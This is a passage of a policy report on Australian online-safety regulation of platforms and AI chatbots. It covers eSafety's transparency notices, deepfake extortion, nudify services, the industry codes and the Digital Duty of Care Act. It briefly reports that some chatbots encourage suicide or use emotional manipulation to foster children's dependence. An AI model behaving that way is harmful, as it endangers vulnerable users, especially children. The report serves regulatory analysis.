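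Some of these gaps exist because end-to-end encryption prevents companies from reading messages on their own servers. But Teams is not end-to-end encrypted by default, so encryption does not explain Microsoft's gap there. In AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026), Inman Grant said that technology to detect newly created material already exists but companies are not using it consistently.

eSafety announced the second report as covering both real and AI-generated abuse material. But the summary page, eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2*, has almost nothing on the second kind. It mentions Gemini once, in a list of Google services that check for new CSEA. eSafety puts more detailed answers in a separate interactive summary.

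### Sexual extortion with fabricated images

The periodic notices also cover sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to share intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more. eSafety wrote in the first report that offenders increasingly use deepfakes for this, which lets them threaten people who have never sent anyone a nude photo.

eSafety did not publish a count of such cases. It received 2,206 complaints of sexual extortion in the second half of 2025, 85% of them from males, but did not separate real images from fabricated ones. The July 2026 summary even defines the crime in terms of images that victims were tricked or coerced into sending, which leaves deepfakes out.

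The safeguard that eSafety recommends most strongly is language analysis software. Offenders tend to reuse the same scripts, and the software can estimate how likely a message is to come from one. It does not need to see an image, so it would work whether or not the image is real. Discord tried such software in 2024 but dropped it because the results were not accurate enough. Apple did not use it on iMessage, and Snap used it only on messages that users had reported. Snap also warned teenagers who received messages from risky accounts, but only 0.30% of the Australians who saw a warning clicked to report or block the sender.

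Apple's approach is especially weak against deepfakes. It relied on detecting nudity in images that people sent, and users could report a blackmailer from within iMessage only if there was such an image to report. A victim therefore could not use iMessage to report someone who threatened to post a fake picture but never sent it.

Meta began using large language models to look for adults grooming children in private messages on Instagram, without waiting for a user's report, and has started to extend this to sexual extortion.

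Hash matching may also help if criminals reuse fake pictures. In *Australia’s internet watchdog finds tech giants still failing to protect kids*, Rintoul quotes Inman Grant as saying that eSafety had given several companies the most common scripts and "commonly used fake imagery". Platforms could add those pictures to a hash database. But Inman Grant may have meant the photos that offenders use to pose as someone else, not deepfakes of victims.

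### eSafety's evidence to the federal AI inquiry

eSafety gave a broader account of deepfakes in its submission to the federal parliament's inquiry into AI, which opened hearings in Sydney on 20 October 2026. As The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) recounts, the submission describes increasing incidents in which teenage boys turn publicly available photos of girls into sexualised images and videos. eSafety has helped to introduce a reporting system for schools in response.

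The Queenslander gives no figure for the increase, despite the word "surging" in its headline. The only number it takes from eSafety's evidence comes from the regulator's own enforcement work. Eight of the most widely used nudify services, which make fake nude images of real people, had left Australia or tightened their rules. That figure measures what eSafety has done about the supply of these tools, but it does not show how many deepfakes people are making or whether the number is falling.

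The submission also describes how face swaps, fake dance videos and cruel memes can cause serious distress without meeting the threshold for any of eSafety's complaint schemes, in which case eSafety may be unable to seek their removal. By contrast, eSafety can order the removal of intimate images, and it reports a 98% success rate in getting them taken down.

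## From voluntary expectations to binding law on AI services

A transparency notice only requires a company to report to eSafety, so a company can comply by saying that its chatbot has no safeguards. To make companies add safeguards, eSafety relies on codes and standards, which carry large fines. From around the end of 2027, it should also be able to rely on the Digital Duty of Care Act.

### The codes and standards for AI services

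Industry groups draft the codes, which become enforceable once eSafety registers them. eSafety can also write a standard itself. According to a Parliament of Australia committee report, the rules came in two phases. The first covers child sexual exploitation and abuse, pro-terror material, extreme crime and violence, and drug-related content. Companies must detect and remove such material and combat its generation, so the rules can apply to a company whose model produces an abuse image as well as to one that hosts it.

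The second phase deals mostly with material that is legal for adults, such as pornography and simulated gambling, and aims to keep it away from children. According to AEI's *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), eSafety registered six of these codes on 9 September 2025, and they cover AI companions. Bloomberg's *AI Chatbots Are ‘Clear Danger’ to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says* (2025) reported that Inman Grant called chatbots that encourage suicide or hold sexually explicit conversations a "clear and present danger" to children.

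These codes took effect for AI services on 9 March 2026. The main practical change for a companion app that offers explicit chat is age assurance. JanitorAI, for example, cited the codes when it announced age checks for Australian users.

### From a finding to a penalty

When eSafety published the companion findings, Cyber Daily's *AI giants face fines of $49.5m if tech isn't child-safe* (2026) linked them to what was then the maximum fine under the codes. The link is indirect because the companies had described their practices between July and September 2025, more than five months before the age-restriction codes began to apply to them on 9 March 2026. eSafety could not fine a company for lacking an age check that no code yet required. It would have to show that the gap remained after that date, by testing the service or demanding more information.

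The answers about CSEA are closer to usable evidence because the first-phase rules were already in force, but eSafety does not appear to have taken any of the four companies to court. Its enforcement against AI nudify services has had more visible results, and several of those services have left Australia.

The July 2026 case against Telegram also relies on a first-phase rule, the standard for messaging and similar services. eSafety alleges that Telegram failed to detect and remove known pro-terror videos, including the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shooting and material from the 2022 Buffalo shooting. AdNews quoted Inman Grant as saying the content stayed up long after Telegram "had been put on notice". She may have meant warnings about the videos rather than the transparency notice on terrorist material that Telegram received in March 2024. eSafety does not seem to have tied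 the case to Telegram's answers to that notice. Hash matching could have found the videos because they were already known. A win for eSafety would therefore not settle how hard a company must look for newly generated material.

### X and the single-category ruling

A company's obligations under the codes and standards depend on what kind of service it runs. X won a case about this in August 2026. Both sides agreed that X was a social media service covered by the social media code. But eSafety argued that X was also a "relevant electronic service", a category that includes email and messaging, and that the standard for those services applied too.

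The Federal Court disagreed, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026). It held that the Online Safety Act creates distinct categories and that each service belongs to only one. It reasoned that overlapping categories would leave providers with unclear and possibly conflicting obligations. eSafety was concerned that companies would pick whichever category suited them, but the court replied that classification is an objective question, so providers cannot choose.

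The dispute was about X as a whole, but the ruling probably also affects AI features. Inside X, Grok is part of a social media service, so the social media code would govern it. Grok's separate app is arguably its own service and would probably fall into the category for other websites and apps. The same chatbot could then be subject to different rules depending on where a person opened it. Telegram might also try to use the ruling, since it has public channels that resemble social media.

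### What the Digital Duty of Care Act requires

The government released a draft of the Digital Duty of Care Bill in September 2026 and introduced the bill in October. Parliament passed it on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The governing Labor Party needed the Greens' support in the Senate and accepted several of their amendments. Some details below come from the September draft and may differ in the Act.

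The draft required providers to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". They had to protect adults from seriously harmful material and conduct, such as CSEA or encouragement of suicide. For children, the list was longer and included pornography, content about disordered eating, and design features such as endless feeds. The government describes the Act in similar terms and says it covers AI chatbots. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* also lists chatbot providers among those with specific obligations to under-18s.

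The table compares the new duty with the older rules.

| | Expectations | Codes and standards | Digital duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on companies | No, but they must answer notices | Yes | Yes |
| Main focus | Reasonable steps on user safety | Specified classes of material | Preventing foreseeable harm |
| Maximum fine for falling short | None | A$54.6 million | 5% of global revenue |
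| Position in December 2026 | In force | In force | Passed, with a start planned for about a year later |

Providers must assess their risks in writing every year and identify major design changes that create new harms, according to *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026). Under the draft legislation, an assessment had to cover all reasonably foreseeable risks, and eSafety could demand a copy within 30 days. eSafety could learn more from these assessments than from transparency notices, because companies must look for problems the regulator may not have thought to ask about.

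The draft would also replace the reporting system based on the Expectations. The law firm Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026) explains that eSafety would be able to specify what a report contains and publish it in full, whereas it now publishes summaries. An explicit power to specify a report's contents would make it harder to bring a challenge like X's over the Grok questions. eSafety could also require companies to publish figures on moderation and complaints, and could summon people to give evidence.

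eSafety staff and approved researchers would be able to open accounts under false identities. That would fill an important gap in the companion findings, for which eSafety relied on the companies' word. The false-identity provisions were still in the bill in November, when they appeared in the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

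When the government introduced the bill, the maximum penalty was A$109.2 million, double the maximum for breaching a code, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. The Greens' amendments changed it to 5% of a company's global revenue. That is less than A$109.2 million for a company with revenue below about A$2.2 billion, so small AI companies such as Nomi would face a lower maximum than under the original bill, unless the Act keeps the fixed amount as an alternative.

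The deal with the Greens also gave Australians a right to sue. Legal academic Tina Popa, quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), said the original framework had no dedicated right to compensation for people already harmed. Popa described the new right as one against social media companies. It is less clear whether someone harmed by an AI companion could use it.

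### Chatbots that encourage dependence

The House added a provision on AI chatbots on 28 October 2026. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed the amendment and the government accepted it. It adds certain chatbot behaviour to the material and conduct from which services must protect children. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the provision covers chatbots that both simulate emotional intimacy and encourage or foster a child's dependence on them "in place of human relationships".

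A chatbot would therefore not breach the provision merely by being friendly. Telecompaper notes that children can still use chatbots, although TechRadar's headline, *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*, suggests a broader ban. The second element may be difficult to prove. A child who talks to a chatbot every night may have withdrawn from friends because of it, or may have had few friends to begin with.

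The wording describes behaviour rather than a type of product, so it should also apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT. This matters because far more Australian children use assistants than AI companions. The amendment also fills a gap in the September draft, whose list of harmful design features mainly described social media: recommender systems, endless feeds, engagement counts and disappearing posts.

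Adults get no equivalent protection from chatbots that encourage dependence. An adults-only service would still need reliable age checks to show that it was protecting children.

### New powers over nudify services

Some parts of the Act took effect almost immediately. By 4 December 2026, eSafety could issue removal and blocking notices against apps and websites "predominantly designed or used" to make fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. Under the draft, eSafety could require app stores and search engines to remove access, links and advertising, so it could cut a service off from its customers even if the operator is abroad and ignores eSafety.

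The word "predominantly" leaves out general-purpose tools. Grok can make sexualised images, but most people use it for other things, so eSafety would still have to rely on the codes, the new duty once it starts, and orders to remove individual images.

Companies also face higher penalties for ignoring removal notices. The draft cut the deadline for complying with one from 48 hours to 24.

### When the new rules replace the old ones

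The draft law would replace the existing codes but has not yet done so, although The News International's *Australia tightens rules on internet platforms with new harmful content law* (2026) reported that it replaces them. Under the draft, the duty would start 12 months after Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law, and the existing scheme would remain in place until then. That points to a start around the end of 2027.

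The changeover may take longer for the codes. *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the Office of Impact Analysis' summary of the proposal's expected effects, says the communications department intends the duty to replace them "eventually", after a transition period. An AI company should therefore plan to follow the codes for most of 2027, possibly alongside the duty for a time.

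The change should have little effect on the notices eSafety has already sent. The four AI companion companies have answered theirs. The large platforms' periodic notices ran for two years from July 2024, so eSafety should already have their last reports, although it has published only three rounds. eSafety can keep sending notices under the current system until the new one starts. A company that ignores one of these would probably still be liable after the new system starts, because under Australian law repealing a rule does not normally cancel liability for earlier breaches.

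### Did the transparency reports shape the law?

The companion report did not lead to the companion codes. eSafety registered those codes five weeks before it sent the notices.

The government also announced the duty of care almost a year before the companion notices, in November 2024, after Delia Rickard recommended it in her independent review of the Online Safety Act. In later accounts, the government credits that review and public consultation. It dates one round of consultation to between November 2025 and January 2026, and *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (Australian Government, 2026) refers to feedback from earlier discussions. The impact summary also relies on the review and cites no transparency report.

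The weakness of the Expectations did influence the law. According to the impact summary, the review found that "unenforceable" Expectations, the codes and a focus on removing content were together no longer enough. Rickard may also have drawn on what eSafety learned from its early notices, but that influence would have come from the scheme in general, not from its findings on AI.

The Chaney amendment is the most plausible case of direct influence. It came seven months after the companion report and two months after the full survey, which asked children about chatbots that tried to keep them talking. Inman Grant had also made the argument publicly in March, when she told ABC radio that companies develop companions "with emotional manipulation in mind", Cyber Daily reported. But when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called for action the night before the vote, he referred to "the stories we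 hear" about people who call a chatbot their best friend.

If eSafety's work influenced the amendment, the survey is a more likely source than the companies' answers. eSafety had asked the four companies mainly about CSEA, self-harm and pornography, so their answers contained little about emotional dependence. An MP or a witness may have cited the report during the debates, but the order of events alone does not show that it changed the law.

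### Objections and replies

The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party objected in particular to the Communications Minister's powers. The draft let the Minister add new kinds of harmful material. Parliament could overturn such a decision, but a company could challenge it in court only for legal error. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vague definitions and large penalties would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

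Communications Minister Anika Wells defended one disputed item, content hostile to women, saying the law was "not about disagreeing with feminism" but about protecting children from content that promotes hatred and violence. eSafety also rejected the warning about free speech, arguing that internet companies rely on engagement to make money, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*. It presumably meant that these companies have little reason to delete popular, lawful posts. That is normally true, but a possible fine of 5% of global revenue gives them a reason to delete such posts. The government's own department accepted that some services might moderate more strictly than intended, and proposed guidance to address this.

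Michael Davis, a research fellow at the University of Technology Sydney, made nearly the opposite criticism of the draft. He argued that listing specific harms makes the duty too narrow and encourages companies to keep taking down content when they should be fixing their systems (UTS, 2026). The Chaney amendment fits this criticism only in part, because it lengthened the list but addresses how a chatbot behaves over time, which a company cannot fix by deleting posts.

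Johnson and Ambrose (2026) argued in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* that eSafety's enforcement powers threaten encryption. The draft exempted lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults". Mallesons asked how a service could know that both people were consenting adults without checking ages and monitoring messages. The exemption may not help chatbot companies, since one side of the conversation is not a person. The final law includes improved privacy safeguards, according to So.

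The department estimated that the reforms would cost Australian businesses an average of A$1.408 million a year over ten years. That is very little for a law that covers most of the internet, but it covers only Australian businesses, and foreign companies run most of the large platforms. The estimate also predates the right to sue, which Johnson and Ambrose said would lead to frivolous lawsuits. Brat complained that the burden on American companies would be disproportionate.

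According to the impact summary, Rickard's review had already suggested that obligations should depend on a service's reach and risk. The review also noted that closer alignment with major overseas regimes would reduce costs for international companies. Wells said the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, giving the example of a café's website. A small AI companion company is unlikely to be exempt, because its product is risky even if it employs few people.

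### The proposed AI safety regulator

In November 2026 the government also proposed a separate AI safety regulator, according to a headline in iTnews. The new body's work could easily overlap with eSafety's, because the Digital Duty of Care Act already makes eSafety responsible for how chatbots treat their users, especially children. A natural division would leave that work with eSafety and give the new regulator dangers that do not depend on a particular user, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Some problems would still concern both. For example, if a model can generate CSEA because of its training data, one regulator might want to examine the model and the other the app that uses it.
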